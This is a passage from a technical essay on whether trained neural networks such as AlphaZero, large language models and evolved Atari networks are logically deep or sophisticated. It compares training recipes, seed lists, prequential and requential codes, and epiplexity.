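For the second inequality, suppose that a near-shortest program of k bits outputs x within B(l) steps. We run all k-bit programs in parallel, list their outputs in order of running time, and insert a marker whenever an l-bit program halts. There are at most 2ˡ markers, and x appears before the last one. The part of the list that contains x and lies between two consecutive markers can serve as the model. Specifying it requires only k, l and the number of markers before it, which take about l bits plus terms of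 order log k. The data is the position of x within that part, and the total length of model and data is close to k.

### Why affordable computations leave almost no sophistication

The theorem has an awkward consequence for trained networks, which follows directly from a counting argument that Ay and colleagues use. Suppose that a near-shortest program for x has k bits and halts within T steps. Let the model be the set of all strings that programs of at most k bits output within T steps. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ such programs, so specifying the position of x in the set takes at most k + 1 bits. Describing the set requires only k, T and some fixed instructions. The total description is barely longer than k bits, so its length is close to K(x), and the model part is tiny.

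For example, consider a network with 10 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 160 billion bits. Suppose its near-shortest program has 50 billion bits and runs for 10²⁵ steps. Writing down the number 50 billion takes 36 bits, and 10²⁵ takes fewer. Even if the fixed instructions need a few thousand bits, the network's sophistication is at most a few thousand bits, given a tolerance of about that size. The other 50 billion bits count as randomness, whatever the network has learned. Nobody could use this model, because listing its members means running about 2<sup>50 billion</sup> programs, but the definition of sophistication doesn't include running time.

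A longer training run would make no difference. Ay and colleagues proved that if a string meets a mild technical condition and its effective complexity exceeds roughly the logarithm of its length, its logical depth must be greater than a tower of powers as high as K(x). They compare this jump in depth to a phase transition. Runs of 10¹² and 10²⁵ steps differ enormously in logical depth, but on the Busy Beaver scale both come to a few bits plus a constant.

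Supplying the training data doesn't change the conclusion either, because the counting argument still works. We let every program in the argument read the data, and the resulting set is just as easy to describe given the data. This holds even though Bédard showed that the equivalence between depth and sophistication can fail when programs receive extra information, because that information may help to solve the halting problem.

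The argument requires a near-shortest program that halts in a feasible time, and a training recipe might be far from the shortest. That possibility leaves less room for high sophistication than it seems to. If the data are a random sample from some distribution, the trained weights are also a random sample, from a distribution that we can describe by giving the data's distribution and the training code. By the sampling result above, that description is almost certainly a good model of the weights. The network could therefore be highly sophisticated only if the data's distribution took very many bits to describe, even with unlimited computing time. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, reaches a similar conclusion for all strings that share little information with the halting sequence, and argues that two-part descriptions need further restrictions. *Algorithmic statistics*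 treats it as a philosophical question whether the real world contains any strings without simple models.

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a simpler case. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that it used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short. Its K is therefore small, and so its sophistication must be too. Yet the networks are large and play better than any human. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, so in this theory there is hardly anything to learn. Finzi and colleagues argue convincingly that a measure with this result misses something.

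### Unstable values and impossible proofs

Sophistication also depends heavily on the tolerance. Antunes, Bauwens and their co-authors proved that for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance c by a constant times log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

Antistochastic strings, as Bédard calls them, show how this can happen. One such string might be a million bits long and have a K of 990,000. Any model that captures more about it than a few of its raw bits takes about 990,000 bits to describe. If the tolerance is somewhat below 10,000 bits, only such a model qualifies, and the sophistication is about 990,000 bits. Once the tolerance is somewhat above 10,000, the set of all million-bit strings also qualifies, and the sophistication drops to the few dozen bits needed to describe that set.

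Antunes and Fortnow tried to avoid the problem with a variant called coarse sophistication, which adds the tolerance to the score as a penalty instead of fixing it in advance. But small changes in the penalty's weight can then make the score jump just as much. As with depth, reporting how sophistication varies with the tolerance is safer than giving one figure.

Nobody could prove that a string is highly sophisticated, even if it is. Since sophistication is at most K plus a constant, a proof that it exceeds some number would also prove that K exceeds nearly the same number, and Chaitin's theorem rules this out beyond a fixed limit. Finzi and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand bits for typical machines, whereas the largest AI models take up terabytes. An exhaustive search, which can in principle prove that a string is deep, cannot prove that it is highly sophisticated.

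### Limiting the observer's computing time

Most of these difficulties arise because the definition allows unlimited time for computing with the model. Aaronson describes the same problem for physical systems in *The First Law of Complexodynamics*. A program of about log t bits can compute the state of a system after t steps, so the shortest description hardly grows as the system becomes more disordered. But that program's running time typically grows with t. If we exclude slow programs, the shortest description can grow much faster, and Aaronson thinks the exact kind of limit matters little as long as it is severe enough.

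Finzi and colleagues show that replacing K(x) with Kᵗ(x) in the definition of sophistication does not repair it, because the change brings back the trick with the interpreter. An interpreter that stops after t steps halts on every input, so it qualifies as a model, and the whole program for x can go into the data. Every string's sophistication is then at most the length of this interpreter.

The time limit has to apply to what an observer can do with the model. Finzi and colleagues require the model to be a program that can generate samples and calculate the probability of any string within the limit. The interpreter no longer qualifies in general, because calculating the probability that it outputs x from random input would mean checking a vast number of programs. They call the length of the best model under this restriction epiplexity.

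With a limit of this kind, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has a small K but counts as random for an observer who doesn't have the seed and cannot find it in time. An observer who cannot search a game of chess to the end also benefits from a large model of good play, and the length of that model can count as structure.

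## Is the recipe shorter than the network? The count for three kinds of model

A trained network can be logically deep only if it has a description much shorter than the file of its weights. Otherwise, a program that just prints the file is close to the shortest possible, and it runs fast. The obvious candidate for a shorter description is the training recipe, which is everything that determines a training run: the data and their order, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the random seed. The recipe is shorter than the weights for some networks, but for recent large language models it tends to be many times longer, because it has to include the training text.

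### AlphaZero: rules, code and a seed

AlphaZero learns by self-play and needs no text. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of chess, a grid layout for the board and the moves, a limit on the length of a game, and the typical number of legal moves, which sets how much randomness goes into its choices.

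The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then picks a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations tried it. Gradient steps adjust the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network plays the next games.

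AlphaZero's weights started out random. After nine hours of training, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that people had refined for years, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training it also rediscovered the twelve most common human openings, though no one had supplied them.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*, the main part of the network has 19 blocks of two layers, and each layer applies 256 filters that cover 3 × 3 squares. Each layer has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, so the 38 layers have 22.4 million. The input and output layers bring the total to about 23 million. At 16 bits each, that is about 370 million bits, or 46 megabytes.

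The code is far smaller. *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (erenon, 2018) has under 11,000 characters, or under 88,000 bits at eight bits per character, but it leaves the rules of chess and the network as empty functions. *A Single-Player Alpha Zero Implementation in 250 Lines of Python* is similarly short but handles only games for one player. AlphaZero.jl is more complete. Its core has 2,000 lines, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, or 800,000 bits at 50 characters a line.

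None of these is the program that beat Stockfish. Even the version in DeepMind's OpenSpiel library is a re-implementation for illustration, and OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero* page warns that it is not designed to reach superhuman strength at chess. A wide margin is therefore wise. Ten times the length of AlphaZero.jl's core, to cover the chess rules and the routines for training a network, would be 8 million bits, still about 2% of the length of the weights. The settings add a few dozen numbers, and the seed might take 64 bits.

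The computation was enormous by comparison. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPUs, processors built for neural networks, to play 44 million games in nine hours, at 40 milliseconds per move. That is enough time for about 4 billion moves, or 92 per game. At 800 simulations per move, the network made about 3.2 trillion evaluations. Each evaluation applies nearly every weight once to each of the 64 squares, with a multiplication and an addition each time, so it takes about 3 × 10⁹ FLOPs. The games took about 10²² FLOPs in total. By the same method, the 700,000 gradient steps, with 4,096 positions each, took only about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for AlphaZero, which is too low to include the games.

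These figures make AlphaZero a strong candidate for depth. The program that prints its weights is fast, but it is about 360 million bits longer than the recipe. AlphaZero is therefore deep, at a very high significance level, unless a much faster program of moderate length produces the same weights. Nobody has found such a program, though one can't be ruled out.

Finzi and colleagues find it puzzling that AlphaZero plays so well when its K is so small. Logical depth explains part of this, because the training run added almost nothing to K but may have added as many as 10²² steps of depth. The slow growth law allows that much depth because the run was long.

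In erenon's pseudocode, 5,000 jobs play games independently, and each fetches the latest saved network before it starts a new game. Which games are available at a given gradient step depends on small differences in speed between machines, which the random seed doesn't control, so the recipe also needs a log of which job finished next. Each game adds log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits, to the log. For 44 million games that makes 540 million bits, more than the weights take. The log would probably compress well, since similar machines run at similar speeds, but nobody has measured by how much.

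So the network that beat Stockfish in 2017 may not have a recipe shorter than its weights. A variant would have one if it stored the games in a fixed order and did its arithmetic identically every time. There is no obvious reason it would play worse.

### Language models: the text has to be counted

For a language model the data dominate the recipe. Suppose a model has N weights of 16 bits and trains on D tokens, which take h bits each after compression. The recipe is then about hD bits long, plus a comparatively tiny amount for the code, and the weights take 16N bits. The recipe is shorter only if

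hD / N < 16

If the compressor is a good language model, about 3 bits per token is a reasonable value for h. It would be higher for an ordinary file compressor. With h = 3, the recipe is shorter than the weights only below about 5.3 tokens per weight. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, the compressed text takes up 60 bits per weight, and the recipe is nearly four times as long as the weights.

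Actual models vary in size and training compute. Epoch AI gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion. Dividing the FLOPs by 6N gives an estimate of the number of training tokens. Apertus is a fully open model that its Swiss developers released in 2025 with open training data and code. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

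| Model | Tokens per weight | Compressed text, bits per weight | Stored weights, bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 20 | 60 | 16 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 38.6 | 116 | 16 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 214 | 643 | 16 |

GPT-3 passes the test because its recipe is about a third as long as its weights. The later models fail because their recipes are much longer than their weights. Their developers trained smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. The result also depends on counting 16 bits per weight. Engineers often round the weights of a finished model to 4 bits, usually with little loss of quality. The rounded network is a different object, but if we counted 4 bits per weight, even GPT-3's recipe would be longer than its weights.

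The figure of 3 bits per token slightly understates the recipe's length, because it leaves out the size of the compressor. If the compressor is a trained network, its weights add to that length, unless the decompressor can learn from the text as it decodes.

The long recipes for Llama and Apertus are no evidence that these networks are deep, because a program that prints the weights is both shorter and faster. If the weights are nearly incompressible, this program is close to the shortest possible and the network is shallow. If a much shorter description exists, the network may still be deep, but any argument for its depth has to be based on that description and how long it takes to run.

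The comparison changes under relative depth, which doesn't count the data, so the recipe is only the code, the settings and the seed. Even if these take 10 million bits, or 25,000 lines of code, the weights of Llama 3.1-405B take 6.5 trillion bits, 650,000 times as many. Its training run also took thousands of times as many FLOPs as AlphaZero's. Relative to its data, a large language model is therefore an even stronger candidate for depth than AlphaZero, though the same doubt remains about whether a faster program could produce the weights.

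An archive that holds an open model and its training data may also be deep, even if the file of weights alone is not. As far as anyone knows, a fast program for producing the archive has to contain both the data and the weights, while a slow one can contain just the data and the training code and compute the weights.

### Networks stored as lists of seeds

Some networks have a description thousands of times shorter than their weights but are logically shallow. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2017) trained networks with over four million weights to play Atari games without using gradients. The method started with 1,000 random networks, scored each one by letting it play, and kept the best 20 as parents. The next generation consisted of one unchanged copy of the best network and many copies of the parents with random noise added to every weight. This process continued for hundreds of generations.

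The noise came from a large fixed table, and a 28-bit seed said where in the table to start reading. As a formula, a network with weights θₙ₋₁ has offspring with weights

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ ε(τₙ)

where τₙ is the seed, ε(τₙ) is the noise that it selects and σ sets the size of the change. One seed for the starting weights and one for each mutation in its line of descent therefore specify a network completely. A line of 500 mutations takes 14,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. Four million weights at 32 bits each take 16 megabytes, about 9,000 times as much. Such and colleagues report ratios between 8,000 and 50,000 for their final networks. The length of the list depends on the number of mutations and not on the size of the network.

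Even 28 bits per mutation is more than necessary. If a parent never has more than 1,000 offspring, ten bits are enough to identify the survivor. The game can influence the weights only through this selection, so in the example of 500 mutations the network received at most about 5,000 bits from the game.

Rebuilding the network requires the list, the network's layout, the rule for the starting weights, the value of σ, and either the noise table or the short program that filled it. It doesn't require the game or the scores. It takes 500 additions for each of four million weights, or 2 billion in all, which a laptop can do in seconds. The original search went through a billion frames of play and took about four hours on a desktop machine with four graphics processors and 48 processor cores.

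So we can prove that the evolved network is shallow. If the replay program has 20 lines, or 8,000 bits, the program and the list together form a fast description of about 22,000 bits. No program can be compressible by more than its own length, so the network cannot be deep at any significance level above about 22,000 bits. For AlphaZero, the corresponding limit is in the hundreds of millions of bits. Finding the list took hours of search, but logical depth counts only the time to run a program, not the time to find it.

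The method compresses only networks that evolved in this way, because an arbitrary set of weights is not the sum of a few hundred entries in a noise table.

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, achieved something similar for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Their method, MeZO, uses a seed to generate a random direction z, with one number for each weight. It measures the loss L twice, once with the weights θ moved slightly along z and once with them moved the same distance the other way. The difference gives the slope of the loss in that direction, a single number g:

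g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

Here ε is the size of the test movement. The method then subtracts ηgz from the weights, where η is the learning rate. On 7 of 11 tasks with OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within 1% of it, although it took 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning took 625.

One seed can generate the seeds for all the steps, so a record of the run needs only that seed and the value of g at each step. For OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 gigabytes, 20,000 steps at two bytes each come to 40 kilobytes. LoRA, a popular method that saves space by training small add-on matrices, takes 38 megabytes for the same model.

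Recovering the tuned weights from the short record also requires the original model, the noise generator and the learning rates. It doesn't require the training data, as Malladi and colleagues point out, because the values of g already contain everything the data contributed. The conditional complexity K(tuned weights | original weights) is therefore at most about 320,000 bits plus the length of some code.

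The training data would make a record of about the same length. The experiments used 1,000 training examples, which take 300,000 bits if they average 100 tokens at 3 bits each. But computing the tuned model from the data is much slower. With a batch of 1,000 tokens, measuring the loss twice takes about 4,000 FLOPs per weight at every step, while replaying the step from g takes one random number, a multiplication and a subtraction per weight. Relative to the original model, the tuned model is therefore shallow at any significance level much above 320,000 bits.

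The method probably doesn't extend to a whole pretraining run. Malladi and colleagues explain that classical results on this kind of optimisation suggest the number of steps can grow in proportion to the number of weights. In their analysis, fine-tuning avoids this growth because pretraining has already left the model in a region where only a few directions matter much. If training from scratch took even one step per weight, the list of g values would take up 16 bits per weight, making it as long as the network.

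Later researchers have used seeds mostly to save memory and communication during a run. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) adopts the seed lists of Such and colleagues and notes the drawback that a program must rebuild the weights before it can use them. *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) avoids most of the rebuilding by keeping a copy of every current parent on every machine, so a message only has to include the parent's identifier and one new seed.

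*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies the approach to fine-tuning language models. At each step, the method makes many noisy copies of the model, scores each by a reward and updates the weights according to those scores. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) explains how this works without storing the noise. The program resets the random number generator to a copy's seed whenever it needs to add that copy's noise, remove it or use it in the final update. *DART-ES* (2026) builds on the same method for models with billions of weights.

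A run of this kind also leaves a short record. With 30 copies at each of 500 steps, for example, the record would be 15,000 scores, or 30 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Reward-based fine-tuning by random noise therefore adds little depth to the starting model, regardless of what the tasks were or how long the model took to attempt them.

### Depth inherited from human text

A language model may also be deep because the text it learned from is deep. Human writing is a product of biological evolution and a long cultural history, and Bennett would expect it to contain evidence of both. Because training code is short, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the weights' depth is much greater than the data's depth plus the length of the run. If the shortest descriptions of human text have to simulate much of the history behind it, the text's depth could far exceed the 10²⁵ or so steps of a training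 run, and most of a model's depth could come from the text.

Nobody has proved that human text is deep, though some evidence suggests it. Larger language models with longer training compress text further, so using more computation makes the description shorter, as it would for a deep object. But the trend covers only the range of computation that people have tried, and these compressors get much of their advantage from training on other text.

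It is also unclear how much of the text's depth reaches the weights. Llama 3.1-405B has 16 bits of storage for every 116 bits of compressed text, so it can hold at most about a seventh of the information in its training text. This limit need not matter much, because a small fragment can contain evidence of the entire depth of a large system, as Bennett points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* He adds that this depth may be more than exponential in the size of the fragment.

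By the slow growth law, the weights must be nearly as deep as any deep text that a short, fast program can extract from them. For Llama 3.1-405B, writing out 10,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is fast compared with its training run. But the program that runs the network may take a hundred lines, or perhaps 40,000 bits, and the lengths of the program and the prompts are both subtracted from the significance level. A memorised paragraph is therefore not enough, and the network would have to reproduce something more like a book. Grammar and facts absorbed without memorising any particular passage may also preserve depth, but this argument doesn't cover them.

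Relative depth largely removes the inherited part from the comparison, because the program receives the text as input and only the work of turning it into weights remains. AlphaZero does not need this correction. Although the rules of chess developed over many centuries, they fit in a few thousand bits, and Bennett's measure is unreliable for strings that short.

In Bennett's terms, AlphaZero's recipe is ambitious, because running it takes 10²² FLOPs. Bennett makes a related distinction between physical systems that are only capable of complex behaviour and those in which it has already occurred. AlphaZero's weights are like the second kind of system, if no shortcut to them exists. A language model's recipe is also ambitious, but it may be deep as well, because it contains the training text. The seed list of an evolved Atari network is not ambitious, because it takes only seconds to replay.

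The trained network may itself be wise, if it makes many other deep objects quick to compute. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million and still won the match, so its weights replace a great deal of search. But strong chess moves are not deep objects in general, because Stockfish also finds them quickly without AlphaZero's training. A long enough record of AlphaZero's own moves is a better candidate for a deep object. Without the weights, the only known ways to produce that record are to include it verbatim in the program or to repeat the training.

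Large language models may come closer to Bennett's idea of wisdom because they answer questions in so many fields. But they make mistakes, whereas his standard example, the halting sequence, is always right. The evolved Atari networks cannot be wise in this sense, however well they play, because a two-kilobyte list and a few seconds of addition are enough to produce them.

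## Measured description lengths of trained networks

A recipe that includes all the training text is longer than the weights of most recent language models, but these models may have other, much shorter descriptions. A network doesn't retain every word of its training text, so a description of it shouldn't have to include all of that text.

Rounding each of a network's finished weights to 4 bits shortens its description, but the length still grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with billions of weights that has trained on only a few examples. The training code, the random seed and the examples make a very short description of this network, but nobody could find that description by looking for patterns in the weights. The shortest descriptions so far therefore record the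 training run, from which the weights can be rebuilt.

### The prequential code

A prequential code compresses the training data using the network as it learns. The method comes from 1980s statistics, and Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. Only Alice has the category labels, and she wants to send them to Bob. Each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so sending all the labels uncompressed takes about 166,000 bits.

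Alice can send Bob the labels in fewer bits if they share a good model. If the model gives the true label probability p, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, or about 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But Bob has no trained model, and sending him the weights of one would take far more bits than sending the labels.

Alice and Bob start from the same untrained network. Alice sends the first block of labels in plain form, and both of them train on it. Because they use the same code, data and seed, they end up with the same weights. Alice then encodes the next block using the network's predictions, and both retrain on everything she has sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels. He can then train the final network himself, so Alice doesn't need to send him the weights.

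Blier and Ollivier encoded the CIFAR-10 training labels in 45,300 bits, or 0.9 bits per label, using a network that classified 93.3% of new photographs correctly. The weights of a network with similar accuracy take 428 million bits at 32 bits each, and more than 14 million even after compression. The network's predictions account for little of this difference, because the labels take only 166,000 bits without them. The 45,300 bits don't include the photographs, which the receiver already has. Adding the length of the training code therefore gives an upper bound on K(weights | photographs), but K(weights) may be much larger.

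A language model has to predict the text itself, so there are no free inputs. In a single pass through the text, a program can encode each batch with the current network and then take a gradient step on that batch. The loss on the batch, measured in bits, is the length of its code. The total is

L = Σₜ log₂ (1 / Pₜ(Xₜ))

where Xₜ is the batch at step t and Pₜ(Xₜ) is the probability that the network gives it before training on it. This is the area under the loss curve, the graph of the loss against the amount of text. Suppose the loss averages 8 bits per token over the first 100 million tokens and 5 bits over the next 1.9 billion. The code then takes 0.8 + 9.5 = 10.3 billion bits.

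Most of those bits describe the text rather than what the network learned from it. If the final loss is 4.8 bits per token, each further token adds about 4.8 bits to the code, even after the network stops improving. A network trained on coin tosses would have a very long prequential code despite having learned nothing.

### Subtracting the text

A common estimate of the network's description length alone counts only the area above the final loss. In the example, the text takes 4.8 × 2 billion = 9.6 billion bits given the finished network, which leaves 0.7 billion for the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses this estimate, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a similar one that subtracts the loss on new data instead.

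Finzi and colleagues explain that the estimate isn't rigorous because both 10.3 and 9.6 billion are upper bounds on the true lengths, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything. The subtraction also doesn't produce a program that outputs the network, so the estimated length has no corresponding running time. This is a serious drawback for measuring depth, which depends on both.

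Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justified this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They proved that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss is, on average, at least the length of the weights in a certain ideal code. This code gives short descriptions to weights that the training method is likely to produce from the given inputs. But a decoder would have to know how likely each set of weights is, taking into account all the labels the inputs might have had. The theorem also doesn't cover language models that see each text once, because they don't fit the text closely enough.

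### The requential code

Qiu and colleagues start from the observation that a network doesn't depend on the exact text in its training data. Other text of the same kind would have done about as well. Their requential code describes a network, the student, that trains on text it has generated itself. A second network, the teacher, usually trains on real text and decides which of the student's samples to use. Each step of the run goes as follows:

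1. The student generates numbered candidate batches, using a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's own probabilities.
3. The encoder stores the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student takes a gradient step on that candidate.

A decoder with the same seed and the same untrained student can regenerate the accepted candidate from its number and take the same gradient step without the teacher or the real text.

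A biased coin illustrates the saving. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 3/4. If the teacher accepts every head but only a random third of the tails, heads make up 3/4 of the accepted tosses, as they should. The cost depends on how much the two networks disagree, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures:

KL(Q‖P) = average of log₂ (Q(x) / P(x)) over samples x from the teacher

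Here Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to x. For the coin, the divergence is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits per toss. Recording a million of the teacher's tosses exactly would take about 811,000 bits. Selecting a suitable million from the student's proposals takes about 189,000 bits, or almost none if their probabilities already match.

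For a whole run, Qiu and colleagues proved that the expected length of each message, summed over all steps, is at most

Σₜ [ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 ]

The last two terms are the extra bits needed to write down the candidate's number. They add about 40 bits for the million tosses and are similarly negligible for large batches of text.

To find the right candidate, the encoder has to search through about 2 to the power KL candidates at each step. With half a million tokens in a batch and a divergence of 0.1 bits per token, that is about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Qiu and colleagues therefore never produced the coded file for their networks, but logical depth only requires that the short program exists. To calculate the file's length, they trained the student on batches drawn directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and added up the divergences. They estimated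 that, for a network with 100 million weights, the actual code would almost certainly be within 1% of the calculated length.

The requential code resembles the seed lists of evolved Atari networks, where the game influences the weights only through selection. Replaying a seed list takes only additions, but decoding a requential code requires generating every accepted batch and taking a gradient step on it, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

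### What the measurements found

Qiu and colleagues tested the code on networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They trained one on web text character by character, another on web text in ordinary tokens, and a third on small greyscale images pixel by pixel. The teacher had the same design as the student and was trained on real data. To keep the code short, they averaged the teacher's weights over recent steps. They also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student and retrained it on real data until it was as good as before, which usually reduced the disagreement between the two.

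The requential code took one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. Its total length was less than that of the weights stored at 4 bits each, by a wide margin for the characters and images and a smaller one for the ordinary tokens. The prequential code was longer than the weights stored at 32 bits each, so it was useless as a description of the network.

For language models trained at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the requential code takes close to 1 bit per weight, while the compressed training text would take about 60 bits per weight. The code also takes fewer bits per weight as the models grow.

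Qiu and colleagues compared networks of up to a billion weights on the ordinary tokens. As the number of weights rose about a hundredfold, the total code needed to reach the smallest network's final loss became shorter. Larger networks learn more from each sample, so they need less guidance from the teacher. But they also take more computation to replay, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the reduction in code length to this. They think it plausible that using more computation on the small networks would shorten their codes too.

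The lengths are also as expected on data for which the answer is known. After 5 billion tokens, networks trained on random strings or on simple repeating ones had short codes, and networks trained on images or text had much longer ones. The prequential code was about as long for random strings as for images and text.

### Length against decoding time

The table compares four ways to describe a network with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens. The decoding times for the last two come from the rule of 6 FLOPs per weight per token.

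| Description | Length in bits | Work to decode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | Copying the file | The network |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.4 billion | A few operations per weight | An approximation of the network |
| Prequential code | Over 3.2 billion | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | The network and its training data |
| Requential code | Under 0.4 billion | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs | The student |

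The student is a much better candidate for depth than one would expect from comparing the size of its training data with the size of its weights. Its requential code contains everything it learned from the text, so the comparison doesn't have to leave the training data out of the count. The code is more than a billion bits shorter than the student's weights at 16 bits each. A program that prints those weights can therefore be compressed by more than a billion bits, so it is not near-minimal. Running the only known description that short takes some ten billion times as many operations as copying the weight file.

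This doesn't prove that the student is deep. All the lengths in the table are upper bounds, and a faster program of similar length may exist. The requential code is probably longer than it needs to be, because it encodes everything the student learned during training, including what later training erased.

The case is weaker if a network that only behaves like the student is good enough. Weights rounded to 4 bits come close to that, and for the ordinary tokens they take only somewhat more space than the requential code. Qiu and colleagues also found that 4-bit weights are competitive for small networks trained on a great deal of data. The requential code's advantage may be smaller for many recent models, which have trained on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The advantage is largest for big networks with relatively little training data, whose requential codes can take well under 1 bit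 per weight, the minimum for rounded weights.

The code is also exact only for the student. A developer who has trained a network on real text in the usual way can use it as a teacher to obtain a student that behaves similarly but has different weights. The original weights depend on accidents such as the exact wording and order of the text. Lossless compression can shorten the weight file somewhat, but decompressing it is quick. For networks trained on 20 or more tokens per weight, nobody has found a drastically shorter description that reproduces the weights exactly when the training data is counted as part of the description, so the original weights may be shallow even if the student is deep.

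*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats weights as advice, the term in complexity theory for a string that an algorithm receives in addition to its input. Fortnow argues informally that this advice stores computing time as well as data, because training takes months while an answer takes seconds or minutes. Bennett's wise objects save time in much the same way. Fortnow doesn't claim, though, that the weights couldn't be computed faster.

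### Epiplexity

Epiplexity is the length of the best model of some data when computing time is limited. The candidates are the programs P that can generate samples and calculate probabilities within T steps. For a random data set X, the best model P* is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of the data given the model. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity S_T(X) and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures the part of the data that still looks random.

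Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. Fortnow proved a related result, which is roughly that any efficiently computable model that fits the generator's output at least as well as uniform coin tosses do must itself be nearly uniform. Proving that epiplexity is ever large is much harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues could show only that for some data it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

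In practice, epiplexity is estimated by training networks of many sizes and measuring the length of their descriptions with either a prequential or a requential code. The time limit has to cover both rebuilding the network and applying it to the data. The prequential estimate, with the final loss subtracted, is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two usually rank data sets similarly.

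The prequential estimate also gives a formula for large data sets, based on how a network's loss falls with more data. For D tokens and an arbitrarily large network, the epiplexity approaches

S = β / (1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where D₀ and β describe how quickly the loss falls. With the published values for text, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits, after conversion from natural logarithms. The random part is about 2.7 trillion bits. A trillion tokens of images with 32 × 32 pixels come to only about 5 billion bits of epiplexity. These figures inherit the weaknesses of the prequential estimate, but smaller experiments with the requential code also ranked text above images.

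### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on data whose rules are completely known. They took rows of 64 cells, ran a cellular automaton for 48 steps and trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the final row from the first. They used three rules. For a cell b with left neighbour a and right neighbour c, the next value is

- Rule 15: the opposite of a
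- Rule 30: a ⊕ (b or c)
- Rule 54: b ⊕ (a or c)

Under Rule 15, 48 steps shift the pattern by 48 cells, because the reversals cancel out. The networks learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity and little entropy. For Rule 30 the loss hardly fell, so the data had maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. For Rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the epiplexity was high. Yet Rule 54 is Rule 30 with a and b exchanged, and both take the same number of steps to run. K and logical depth therefore hardly distinguish the two data sets, even though the networks learned much more from Rule 54 than from Rule 30.

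In a further experiment with Rule 54, over 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly and others first wrote out intermediate rows. With little computation, the networks that predicted directly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose with more computation. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned about patterns that travel along the row and collide, though they didn't examine the weights to check. Beyond a certain amount of computation, networks that wrote out every fourth row suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the rule and were applying it step by step. Writing out fewer intermediate rows gave no advantage.

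This is a small-scale example of the trade-off that logical depth is about. Applying the rule step by step takes fewer bits to describe but more time to run than the shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden drop as unusual. For natural data, they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any practical compute budget.

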